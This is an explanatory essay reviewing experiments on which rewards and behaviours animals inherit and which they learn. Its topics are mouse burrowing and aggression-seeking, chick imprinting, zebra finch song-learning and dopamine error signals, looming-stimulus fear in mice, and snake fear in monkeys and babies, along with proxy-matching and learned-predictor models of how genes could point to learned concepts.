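Courtship also seems to have some value of its own. Males learn to prefer an odour that accompanied courting, and activating a group of male-specific neurons that promote courtship can produce the same preference. Those neurons connect to many of the dopamine neurons that flies use to learn about smells. Courtship without copulation leaves drinking unchanged, but the drinking and odour tests could easily be sensitive to different rewards.

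A male fly begins to court before he has ever copulated, so past reward from copulation can't explain his first courtship. The simplest interpretation is that male flies inherit both the courtship behavior and a reward for completing it. The inherited behavior lets an inexperienced male court, and the reward lets him learn local details, such as the smell of a place where he found a mate.

### Mice that work for a chance to attack

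Some male mice will seek out a fight, although aggression looks like an even clearer case of a triggered action because males often attack an unfamiliar male that enters their cage. In *Hypothalamic control of male aggression-seeking behavior*, Falkner, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) let males start trials that gave them brief access to a weaker male they could attack. Some quickly learned to start trials and did so repeatedly, although the weaker male posed no threat until they summoned him.

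Other laboratories use a lever. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* (2026), pressing the lever produces a tone and, five seconds after the press, opens a door to admit another male. A second lever that does nothing is always available, which helps researchers distinguish pressing for an opponent from general restlessness.

Pressing a lever isn't part of how mice fight, so attack can't be only a reflex to an intruder. But a male might be pressing the lever to get company, which has its own circuits in the hypothalamus. Falkner and colleagues recorded from a part of the hypothalamus known for its role in attack. Its neurons were active while males sought a fight, and their activity changed as the males learned the task and again when their efforts stopped producing an opponent. Inactivating the region reduced the seeking, and stimulating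 it made males seek a fight sooner. These results make company a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

The result also links an inherited action to a learned pursuit within one small brain region, though the two remain partly separate. Minakuchi, Guthman and colleagues (2022), in *Independent inhibitory control mechanisms for aggressive motivation and action*, found that different inhibitory signals restrain the motivation to seek a fight and the attack itself, so selection could in principle change one without changing the other.

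It is less certain whether the reward is hardwired. In the lever experiment, each resident first had ten-minute encounters with other males on three consecutive days, so the mice could already have learned what a fight was like. A stricter test would use males that had never won a fight.

### The genetics of a burrow

A fight leaves nothing behind, but a burrow outlasts the digging. Genes could therefore make a mouse dig, make digging rewarding, or make it rewarding to have a burrow. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of behaviour:

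| What the mouse inherits | Will it learn a new act to reach sand? | Will it stop digging if it already has a good burrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Digging as a reaction to sand | No | Not necessarily |
| A reward for digging | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A reward for having a burrow | Yes, if it lacks one | Yes |

Researchers can study how burrowing evolved by comparing two closely related North American mice. The deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs a single short tunnel. The oldfield mouse, *P. polionotus*, lives in open country with little cover. It digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and a second tunnel that rises from the nest and ends just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel.

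In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) put captive-reared mice of both species in large boxes, each with 700 kilograms of packed sand. After two nights, the researchers filled each burrow with foam and measured the cast. The mice had never encountered sand or had a chance to burrow, but they dug the burrows typical of their species.

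The two species can interbreed, and their hybrids dug like oldfield mice. Weber and colleagues then mated the hybrids with deer mice. Each of the 272 offspring had a 50% chance of inheriting the oldfield version of any given gene. If a full-length entrance tunnel required the oldfield versions of three unlinked genes, about 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the mice, or 34, should have dug one, and 36 did. An escape tunnel was dug by 46%, close to the 50% expected if it required the oldfield version of a single gene.

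Genetic mapping gave similar results. Three regions on different chromosomes affected the entrance tunnel, each adding about 3 centimetres to its length, and a fourth affected only the escape tunnel. The first three together explained only about 15% of the variation in entrance tunnel length, and the fourth explained only 6% of the variation in escape tunnels. A region can also contain many genes. The experiment shows that evolution can change parts of a burrow separately, but it does not show that four genes contain a plan for a burrow.

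### Skill or motivation

Longer tunnels might come from digging better or from wanting to dig more. *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (Metz, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reports signs that oldfield mice want to dig more. Some dug complete burrows at 17 days old, ten days before any deer mouse did. They were smaller than deer mice of the same age and ran less far on a wheel, so they were not stronger or more active in general. Nearly all the young mice of both species at least scraped a hollow, so young deer mice could evidently dig. Pups raised by parents of the other species still dug like their own species.

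Among 60 mice from a new cross, those that burrowed early went on to dig longer tunnels as adults. One genetic marker predicted both traits. Mice with an oldfield version at that marker were more likely to burrow early (65% versus 39%) and dug longer tunnels as adults (an average of 28 centimetres versus 22). Metz and colleagues suggest that a stronger inherited drive to burrow could explain both effects. "Drive" here means a general urge to dig, since no one has identified a bodily variable that digging returns to a set point.

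Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues filmed mice digging in a transparent tube of sand for *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution* (2023). In an hour, oldfield mice dug 13.5 centimetres on average and deer mice 1.25. The oldfield mice started sooner and spent more time digging, which suggests greater motivation. Both species used the same set of movements, but powerful kicks with the hind legs, which throw loose sand backwards, made up 30% of the digging movements in oldfield mice and under 3% in deer mice.

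Harringmeyer and colleagues then bred deer mice with one stretch of oldfield DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome. One copy lengthened their burrows from 11.0 to 13.6 centimetres. These mice did not start digging significantly sooner or dig significantly longer than their siblings, but hind kicks rose from about 4% of their digging movements to nearly 8%. This region seems to affect how the mice dig rather than how much they want to, although a small effect on motivation could have gone undetected. Other genetic differences must account for the extra time oldfield mice spend digging. Natural selection appears to have changed the action and the motivation through at least partly different genes.

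### Digging with no need for a burrow

Time spent digging is still an imperfect measure of reward, because a mouse with a more sensitive reflex to sand would also start sooner and dig for longer. The lever test can separate reward from reflex, and in the 1960s experimenters taught deer mice to press a bar for the chance to dig sand. In another experiment from that decade, laboratory mice could walk between two chambers through an open tube or dig through one that was constantly refilled with sand. Within five days they were digging more than 4.5 kilograms in 45 minutes. They would dig at one end of the sand-filled tube, run through the open tube and start digging at the other end.

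Sherwin, Haug and colleagues (2004), in *Studies on the motivation for burrowing by laboratory mice*, tested more directly whether the reward is the digging or the burrow. They let eight mice burrow in two compartments of peat, destroyed the burrows in one and then gave the mice access to both. The mice spent as long burrowing as before, and burrowing time did not differ significantly between the compartment with intact burrows and the one without. In a second experiment, five mice kept working for access to digging material as the work required increased.

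Both experiments were small, and the mice in the second may have wanted to explore or hide in the material as well as dig in it. But together with the bar-pressing, the experiments support the middle row of the table. Mice seem to find digging rewarding even when they have no use for another burrow. To make digging rewarding, genes would only need to link reward to signals from the mouse's movements or from sand against its paws, whereas a reward for having a burrow would require some way of recognising one.

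Oldfield mice dig escape tunnels even in laboratories where no snake has ever appeared. They start at 19 days old, even when raised by deer mice, which never dig them. The tunnel looks purposeful, but an inherited tendency to dig upwards from the nest and stop near the surface would be enough to produce it. The mouse would not need to represent an exit, a snake or its own survival. The tendency spread because the tunnels were useful to the mouse's ancestors, but we can infer little from this about what the mouse wants. Innate behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a hardwired reward unless the animal will also learn something new or give something up for the chance to perform it.

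## Imprinting and birdsong

A reward for digging needs only signals from a mouse's paws, and sand feels much the same to every mouse. A newly hatched chick, however, has to stay close to its mother, and its genes can't specify her appearance in advance because no two hens look exactly alike. A young male zebra finch likewise has to copy the song of one particular adult. Both birds come to value something that their genes cannot have specified in detail.

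### What a chick prefers before it has seen anything

Chicks can walk soon after hatching, so experimenters can hatch them in darkness and choose the first thing they see. *When shapes are more than shapes* points out that nobody can withhold early experience from a human baby this way, which makes chicks better subjects for testing innateness.

Evidence of an untrained preference came from chicks with brain damage. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a small part of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). The damage abolished the chicks' learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder, but only weakened their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. Something about the fowl evidently attracted chicks even without the IMM.

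According to *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, chicks preferred a whole stuffed fowl to a "texture-fowl", a box with jumbled pieces of fowl stuck to its sides. The head and neck mattered most, and later work narrowed the attraction to the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The attraction extends to other species. Chicks with no visual experience also approached a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, and two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled versions of them.

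Movement attracts chicks too. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that newly hatched chicks approached animated points of light that moved like a walking animal, even when the animal was a cat. Other experiments found preferences for objects that start moving by themselves or change speed without being pushed. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, add that newly hatched chicks approach large objects and red ones.

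Each preference could come from an innate detector, a circuit that responds to a simple sensory pattern without training. The preference for the fowl appears only if the chick gets some stimulation, such as handling, light or a hen's call, between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching. But the chick doesn't have to see a hen first, so the preference counts as hardwired in the sense used here.

The location of these detectors is less clear. When researchers compared chicks that preferred the intact fowl with chicks that preferred the scrambled one, they found no difference in activity in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus. But seeing a live chick, or an object that changes speed by itself, activates two deep forebrain regions: the septum and the preoptic area, which lies next to the hypothalamus.

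### How one object becomes the mother

A preference for faces and animal movement would keep a chick near hens in general. To stay with its own mother, the chick has to learn what she looks like, which it does just by looking at her, a process called filial imprinting. As little as 15 minutes of exposure can produce a learned preference, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, and in laboratories chicks imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays.

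Chicks also pass a version of the lever test, which is better evidence of reward than following, because following could be a reflex. In an experiment that McCabe describes, chicks saw either a red or a yellow stimulus and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After an hour of exposure they chose the familiar colour, but after only 15 minutes they chose the other one. This early preference for novelty may help a chick learn what its mother looks like from several angles, because her back is slightly new to a chick that has seen only her side. The pedal pressing shows that seeing the stimulus was rewarding, and which colour was more rewarding depended on what the chick had already seen.

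The IMM appears to store the memory. After imprinting, its neurons respond more strongly to the familiar object. Blocking NMDA receptors there prevents imprinting without detectably affecting sight or movement. Chicks with a damaged IMM can still see well enough to learn to tell two visual stimuli apart in another task.

Chicks also need sleep to retain the imprinted memory. Experimenters trained chicks in a running wheel and then left them in darkness. When the experimenters turned the wheel slowly once every half hour for the next six hours, the chicks showed no sign of imprinting the following day, but they remembered if the same disturbance began six hours later.

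Young birds can learn quite abstract things. In one experiment, ducklings spent about half an hour with a moving stimulus made of two parts, which either matched or differed in shape or colour. When offered two new stimuli, they tended to follow the one whose parts had the same relationship as those of the first. A duckling could become attached to "two things that match", which it is very unlikely to have evolved to value.

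Genes cannot specify in advance which cells will represent a particular hen, just as they cannot for "my nest". But the IMM itself develops in a predictable place, so genes could connect its output to circuits for approach and reward, while experience determines what it stores.

### The geese that followed Lorenz

Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous by hatching greylag geese in an incubator, so that the first large moving thing they saw was him. The goslings followed him as they would have followed a goose. He was large, moved by himself and had a face, so he met the kind of crude test that normally picks out a parent.

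When a gosling mistakenly imprints on a man, the mistake changes what it wants. It will seek him out and avoid strangers, including geese that would have been better parents. A salt-hungry rat makes a similar mistake when it drinks lithium chloride as if it were table salt, but its inherited preference stays the same, and it can learn to avoid the drink.

*Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* calls imprinting irreversible, but experiments that McCabe reviews contradict this. Chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball came to prefer the other color after long enough with it. But when experimenters then isolated the chicks for three days, the preference for the first ball returned. In a later experiment, the first preference returned whichever of two objects came first, so the first attachment seems to leave a lasting trace even when another temporarily replaces it.

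Imprinting usually takes place during a sensitive period of a few days. In ducklings, the start of this period depends strongly on the time since the embryo began to develop. Imprinting itself helps end the period, because a chick that has learned one object avoids unfamiliar ones and so has little chance to learn them.

A thyroid hormone called T3 helps control this timing. Its level in the brain peaks around hatching and rises further when a chick imprints. Blocking the enzyme that makes T3 prevents imprinting, and injecting T3 extends the sensitive period by several days. A hormone can signal when to learn without carrying information about what the mother looks like, so the timing would be fairly easy for genes to specify.

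### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has generalised from imprinting to an account he calls proxy matching. He offered it in a dispute over whether genes can refer to learned concepts. In his account, a simple innate circuit first responds to a proxy, such as a large thing that stays nearby and moves. During a critical phase, the brain also forms more detailed representations, and the innate circuit selects the one that is active when it is. The learned circuit gradually takes over, until the chick follows its mother and ignores other things that would once have set off the innate circuit.

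The proxy can be crude because it only has to work briefly. Suppose a chick's detector responds to anything large that moves by itself, and that in its first two days the chick sees its mother for 97 minutes, a cow for 2 and a cat for 1. If the chick attaches itself to whatever has set off the detector most, it will choose its mother. If it instead followed anything large that moved throughout its life, it would eventually follow the cat.

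A neural network model by Patrick Bateson and Gabriel Horn, which McCabe describes, shows how this could work. One layer detects features such as size and colour, a second learns to recognise particular objects, and a third controls approach. A connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. The model also has a direct route from features to approach, which can carry an innate preference. When a hen appears, the direct route makes the chick approach while a recognition unit responds to her. This strengthens the connection from that unit to approach, until the unit can produce approach without the direct route.

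The chick experiments support much of this. Untrained chicks respond to crude cues, the learned preference is far more specific, and the two depend on at least partly different brain regions. Chicks also form stronger preferences for objects that they find attractive without training. This may be because the innate detector sends a training signal to the IMM, as proxy matching suggests, or because it only makes the chick approach the hen and look at her, so that the chick learns through ordinary exposure. It is also unknown how far a preference for animal-like movement leads to attachment, since chicks might approach some moving things as prey.

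Two findings fit the account less well. Chicks imprint on plain boxes and cylinders that have no face, so the face detector influences which object they choose but isn't necessary for the choice. Chicks with a damaged IMM also still showed some preference for the stuffed fowl after training with it, which suggests that the innate preference persists alongside the learned one. Cannell also applies proxy matching to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy in humans, but the chick experiments provide no direct evidence about those.

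### How a memory can become a standard

A male zebra finch typically memorises an adult tutor's song by about 35 days of age. He starts with quiet babbling, practises thousands of times, and settles on a fixed song at about 90 days. No one feeds him for singing well. He seems to compare what he hears himself sing with what he remembers. If a song were a single pitch, the reward could be

r = −|heard − remembered|

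Suppose one finch remembers its tutor singing at 600 hertz and another remembers 700, and each finch's reward is minus the distance in hertz between its own pitch and the one it remembers. If both sing at 650, each gets −50. If both then sing at 660, the first gets −60 and the second −40, so the first learns to sing lower and the second higher. Both inherited the same formula, and their rewards differ only because their tutors sang at different pitches.

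*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) models a fairly simple way a brain could acquire this formula. In the model, a circuit receives the sound of the tutor's song along with timing signals from a region that will later control singing. Its connections change until it can predict and cancel each part of the song, so the song produces little activity. When the young bird later sings, the circuit cancels correct notes in the same way, but a wrong note leaves activity that signals an error. A missing note does too, because the circuit is cancelling a sound that never came.

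Gong and colleagues used these error signals to train a simple artificial agent, which learned to copy real finch songs. They also compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches, and the version in which learning changed the inhibitory connections matched best. These results do not prove that finches learn this way, but if they do, genes need only build the circuit and make its activity reduce reward, which requires no information about any song.

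### Distorted songs and dopamine

*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (Gadagkar, Puzerey et al., 2016) tested whether finches have such a reward signal by making correct notes sound wrong. In a little under half of each adult male's songs, a computer played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over one chosen syllable as he sang. The experimenters recorded 125 neurons in a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons.

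Seventeen neurons responded to the errors. Their firing dropped by 75% on average after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, their firing rose by 77% at the moment the distortion would have come. Thirteen of the 14 neurons shown to be connected to Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song, responded this way.

The rise in firing after a clean syllable depended on how often that syllable was usually distorted. In ten birds, Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so a clean syllable should produce prediction errors of 0.5 and 0.2. The neurons' firing rose by 67% and 22%, close to that ratio. The same calculation predicts a larger drop when the usually clean syllable is distorted, but the drops were about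 equal. In experiments with food and juice, expectation has a similarly weak effect on how far dopamine neurons' firing drops.

One objection is that the bursts were just unpleasant. *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* notes that bursts of white noise, which many experimenters use to change birds' songs, often make birds stop singing at first, as if startled. But Gadagkar and colleagues used sounds that resembled song, and the neurons responded alike to recordings of clean and distorted songs when the birds were not singing. Even white noise isn't simply unpleasant to finches, which change their songs to avoid it but come to prefer a perch where standing triggers it.

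*Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* suggests that separate channels could explain this contrast. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the region connect to the song system, and these signal errors in the bird's song. Many others respond to noise bursts and may influence where the bird goes. Like the fruit fly, the finch seems to have several reward signals that train different kinds of behaviour.

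A matching note doesn't fit the usual division of rewards into primary and secondary. It is not a primary reward, because the finch must first learn which note to match. It doesn't seem to be a secondary reward either, because the song has not been followed by food, and young males practise before they are old enough to mate. The simplest explanation is that finches inherit a reward for matching a song but have to learn which song to match.

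### When a female is listening

The value of a correct note also depends on whether a female is present. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured dopamine in Area X while males sang alone and while they sang to a female. With a female present, the difference in dopamine between clean and distorted syllables shrank by more than half. Her calls raised dopamine, mainly when they came during his song. Recorded calls, knocks and distorted sounds played during courtship had no reliable effect.

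The males were also thirsty, and had learned that a light meant they could get water. When alone and silent, they went for the water after 78% of the lights. They went least often when singing to a female, and the light then produced a smaller dopamine response. Roeser and colleagues conclude that dopamine signals shift towards whatever the bird is currently prioritizing.

So a finch's reward function must include some signal that a female is present and responding, as well as a comparison between a note and a memory. That signal could come from innate detectors for female calls, from learning, or from both. The failure of recorded calls suggests that timing or some other part of a live exchange matters, though the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

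### Dopamine during natural practice

Young finches might not learn in the same way as adults whose songs are disrupted by a computer. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, therefore measured dopamine in Area X in six young males as they practised undisturbed between 61 and 100 days of age. Dopamine rose when a syllable was closer to its adult form than the bird's recent attempts, and fell when it was further away. Over the course of a day, the song also tended to change in the direction that had earlier brought more dopamine.

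That comparison used the bird's own later song as the standard, which leaves some doubt about what the bird was aiming at. If dopamine reinforced certain sounds for any reason, the song would drift towards them and they would end up in the adult version. Kasdin and colleagues also found, more directly, that when a young bird was adding an element from his tutor's syllable, attempts that contained the element came with more dopamine than attempts without it.

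Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, likewise found that dopamine tracked the quality of a young finch's song from one attempt to the next. They also showed that inputs from a song-control region can raise dopamine release locally through another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, so not all of the release comes from the midbrain neurons' own firing. Young birds need both chemicals to learn, but only dopamine tracks how good the song is.

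These measurements alone can't show that dopamine causes the improvement, and Kasdin and colleagues say that experimenters still need to switch dopamine on or off for particular syllables during development. Cruder interventions suggest a causal role. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches copy their tutors poorly after experimenters deplete dopamine in Area X. When Xiao and Roberts suppressed dopamine signals at the start of song sequences in adult birds, the birds' songs gradually and severely deteriorated (*Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, 2026).

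### What the finch inherits and what it learns

According to an essay in Asterisk, young songbirds have an innate instinct to copy older birds, and they do so using an evaluator that the brain has to build. They also seem to inherit some information about which songs to copy. For *Mind the gap* (2016), Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds learned Bengalese syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song. The experimenters also found neurons in the auditory cortex that respond to these gaps and that, during the learning period, fired selectively to zebra finch song.

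Rhythm may therefore help a young finch choose its own species' song from the sounds around it, much as a face helps a chick choose a hen. Rhythm only biases the choice, since the fostered finches still learned syllables from a tutor of the wrong species, but the gaps between syllables seem to be hardwired.

Memorising the song and practising it also depend on partly different connections. One input to HVC, a region that controls singing, is needed for memorising the song but not for practising it. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* reports that finches copied their tutors poorly if experimenters cut this input before the birds heard the tutor, but not if they cut it afterwards.

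Genes can therefore specify a procedure for acquiring a reward without specifying what the animal will value. The procedure works only if the right target is reliably present early in life, as a hen is for most chicks and an adult male is for most young finches. The inherited cue must also distinguish that target well enough from other things the animal is likely to meet at that age. A chick's attraction to a cat's walk does little harm if hens are much more common than cats. Timing matters because both conditions can stop holding as the animal grows. If a chick's sensitive period began only after it had started to wander, it would meet many more animals that have faces and move by themselves and be more likely to follow the wrong one.

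## Fear of predators, snakes and spiders

A chick has days to learn what its mother looks like, but the first hawk a mouse meets may kill it before it can learn to be afraid. An inherited fear of predators should therefore be especially useful. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey often evolved such a fear, but they had a ready-made predator detector. A real mouse's genes may be able to build only part of such a detector.

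### A dark disc overhead

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice one at a time in a box with a shelter in one corner and a computer screen for a ceiling. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared directly overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's visual field in a quarter of a second, much as a diving bird would. The first time they saw the disc, most of the ten mice ran to the shelter, and the others froze. Three started running before the disc had reached its full size.

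Yilmaz and Meister then changed the disc to find out what the mice were reacting to. No mouse ran within a second when the disc was white, when a white disc shrank, or when a disc darkened without growing. A black disc on a screen below the floor had no effect. Mice ran within a second only when the disc grew by 35 degrees per second. They reacted more slowly and less reliably when it grew ten times faster, and a disc that grew ten times more slowly didn't make them run.

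The mouse therefore seems to inherit a detector for dark edges that spread at a certain speed in the upper part of its view. This is much simpler than an inherited idea of a hawk, and it causes false alarms. *Atypical cortical feedback* gives the example of falling autumn leaves, whose looming shadows mice can learn to ignore.

The pattern also affects what the mouse does. According to *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped in 75% of trials when the disc loomed overhead. When it loomed from the side, they escaped in only 53% and took about four times as long to start. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* reports that a disc sweeping across the screen mainly makes mice freeze. Freezing would make sense if a bird flying past has not yet seen the mouse.

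Experience also affects how mice respond to the disc. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, found that mice rarely escaped from it at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes open. They escaped in 18% of trials at 21 days and 66% at 28 days. Mice kept in the dark between 21 and 28 days old escaped in only 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice kept in the same kind of box with normal lighting, but they froze about four times as often. The darkness evidently changed their response without making them ignore the disc.

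The detector still counts as hardwired in the sense used here, because daylight is part of a mouse's normal environment and these mice had never seen a looming disc. But the dark-reared mice had been able to see for about a week before the test, so the experiment doesn't show how a mouse with no visual experience would react.

### From the eye to the amygdala

The signal travels from the eye to the superior colliculus. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2015) silenced one group of cells there while the disc loomed, and the mice no longer froze. When they activated the same cells without the disc, the mice froze for almost a minute on average and their hearts slowed by 10%. If the box contained a nest, the mice froze, then ran to it and hid for about 14 minutes.

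Wei and colleagues traced a route from these cells through part of the thalamus to the amygdala, which the signal could reach in as little as 6 milliseconds. When they temporarily shut down the amygdala, activating the colliculus no longer made mice freeze.

Running depends partly on another route. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, tested 58 mice that had never seen the disc. Of these, 44 ran and then froze, while 14 only froze. One group of cells in the colliculus connects to the same part of the thalamus and promotes freezing. Another connects to the parabigeminal nucleus, a small cluster of cells nearby, and promotes running. When Shang and colleagues shut down either target, the behaviour associated with the other dominated. The signal's path after the parabigeminal nucleus is less clear. Many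 researchers assumed it continued to the amygdala, but Deichler, Carrasco and colleagues (2020), in *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms*, point out that the nucleus also sends signals back to the colliculus.

These connections run between groups of cells that are distinguishable during development, before the mouse opens its eyes, so a short wiring rule could specify them. But on this evidence, the reaction could be just a reflex.

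Han, Suh and Han (2025), in *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, showed that the looming disc triggers a reflex and can also make mice learn to fear a sound that meant nothing to their ancestors. They presented a tone together with a burst of looming discs five times. The mice later froze when they heard the tone in a different box, but mice that had heard the tone and seen the discs at separate times did not.

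Han and colleagues also disabled certain cells in the parabrachial nucleus, a part of the brainstem that relays pain and other unpleasant signals. These mice still froze when they saw the disc, but they did not learn to fear the tone. The inherited reaction and the signal that trains the mouse therefore depend on at least partly different cells. The experiment does not quite meet the lever test, because freezing is itself an inherited reaction. If a mouse learned to press a lever to keep the disc away, that would be better evidence that it values the disc's absence.

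### Monkeys that watched edited videos

Detecting looming shapes doesn't help an animal notice a snake lying still in the grass. Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are terrified of snakes, but most of those raised in laboratories are not. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory monkeys quickly became afraid of snakes if they watched a wild-reared monkey panic at the sight of one. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) asked whether monkeys could learn to fear anything this way.

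Researchers filmed two monkeys reacting with fear to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film to change what the monkeys appeared to fear. Of 22 laboratory-reared monkeys, some watched a monkey that appeared terrified of a toy snake. The others watched exactly the same behaviour, but with artificial flowers in place of the snake. Before and after the videos, each of the 22 monkeys had to reach over a toy snake or some flowers to get food.

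At first, both groups reached for the food quickly. After 12 sessions of videos, the monkeys in the snake group took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing or backing away. Those in the flower group reached over the flowers as readily as before. In a second experiment with 20 monkeys, Cook and Mineka used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The monkeys learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit.

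None of the observers had encountered snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits before, so earlier experience probably doesn't explain the difference. Movement can't explain it either, because the toys kept still. But with so few objects, it is hard to tell which features mattered. Cook and Mineka considered whether monkeys inherit a complete image of a snake or only respond to certain visual features, but their results did not settle this. They also noted that the fear of crocodiles might be a fear of snakes that had spread to a similar shape.

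Watching other monkeys can easily counteract whatever a monkey inherits. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another experiment by Mineka and Cook, in which monkeys first watched a calm monkey with a snake. When they later watched a frightened monkey, they acquired little or no fear.

### What babies notice

Human children also seem to pick out snakes quickly. In experiments by Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache, three-year-olds and adults found a snake among eight harmless things, such as flowers or frogs, faster than they found a harmless thing among snakes. Babies between 8 and 14 months old also turned to look at a snake faster than at a flower.

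When DeLoache and LoBue showed films of snakes and other animals to babies of 9 to 10 months, the babies didn't seem to be afraid of the snakes. They reacted to all the animals in much the same way. Babies did look longer at a moving snake when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one.

LoBue and Cat Thrasher later measured babies' heart rates and startle responses during similar films. Heart rates were lowest when the babies watched snakes. A slower heart rate often indicates attention, but it could also indicate fear, since the hearts of Wei and colleagues' mice slowed when they froze. The startle responses are more informative. Fear normally makes people startle more strongly, but the babies startled less when they saw a snake and heard a frightened voice.

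### Fear, readiness or attention

There are three common explanations for why so many people and monkeys fear snakes. They might be born with the fear, with a readiness to learn it, or just with a tendency to notice snakes. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, combine elements of all three. They propose an evolved fear module, centred on the amygdala, that responds automatically to things that threatened our ancestors and is largely outside conscious control.

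The laboratory monkeys' calm reaction to their first toy snake is good evidence against an inborn fear of how snakes look, at least when the snakes are still. It is harder to tell a readiness to learn fear of snakes from a tendency to notice them, because monkeys that pay more attention to snakes would also learn to fear them more easily. But if attention is the reason, they should also learn other things about snakes more easily.

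Cook and Mineka had tested this in an earlier experiment, where the same video images of toy snakes and flowers signalled food. The monkeys learned about equally fast with either. They could therefore notice flowers and learn to associate them with food, but they did not learn to fear them. This favours a readiness to learn fear of snakes over a general tendency to notice them.

It doesn't rule out a narrower effect of attention. The babies looked longer at snakes when they heard a frightened voice. If alarm makes monkeys look for something like a snake, they might focus on the snake in a frightening video, overlook the flowers, and learn to fear the snake through an ordinary learning process. Expecting food would not trigger this search. Researchers could test the idea by tracking where monkeys look during the videos. Cook and Mineka couldn't because the monitor blocked their view of the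 monkeys.

The evidence from humans is more mixed. In early experiments, people received electric shocks after seeing pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers or mushrooms. When the shocks stopped, they went on sweating slightly at the snakes and spiders for longer than at the flowers and mushrooms, but some later experiments did not find this difference. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* found that people learned from pictures they could not consciously see, but no better from pictures of snakes than from pictures of wallabies. Adults have also heard about dangerous snakes all their lives, so the monkey experiments are a better test of what is inherited.

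### How the word "spider" becomes frightening

People get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even though they can't see it and no gene could have specified the English word "spider". Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, explains this reaction with a learned predictor, which he also uses to explain some social motives.

In his account, the process begins with a crude innate detector in the brainstem that responds to small, skittering shapes. It would also respond to a centipede, and would miss an odd-looking spider that kept still. The detector makes the person jittery and turns their eyes and attention towards the spider. Meanwhile, the learned predictor works out which concepts go with the reaction. It has three parts:

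- The inputs come mainly from the cortex and represent whatever the person is perceiving or thinking about, such as a spider or a basement.
- The teaching signal comes from the brainstem or hypothalamus and indicates whether the innate reaction is happening.
- The output is a prediction of the reaction, and it can also trigger the reaction.

The predictor strengthens the connections from inputs that are active when the reaction occurs. Genes therefore only need to provide a large set of inputs and a reliable teaching signal, because learning can identify which neurons represent spiders.

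A simple version of the learning rule is

change in weight = learning rate × (teaching signal − output) × input

where each input has a weight and the output is the sum of every input multiplied by its weight. Suppose the teaching signal is 10 when the detector fires, the learning rate is 0.5 and all the weights start at zero. If the person is paying full attention to the spider, its input is 1 and its weight rises to 0.5 × (10 − 0) × 1 = 5. From then on, hearing the word "spider" can activate the same concept and produce an output of 5, which may be enough to make the person nervous.

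Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. If their attention stayed on the daydream, the predictor would link the reaction to Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the detector interrupts the daydream and makes the person think about the spider. He also suggests that the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see, so imagining a spider later can cause nervousness without changing what the predictor has learned.

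### The exercise bike

A critic objected that the predictor should attach fear to too many things. Someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike will also look at the bike, but most people would not come to fear exercise bikes.

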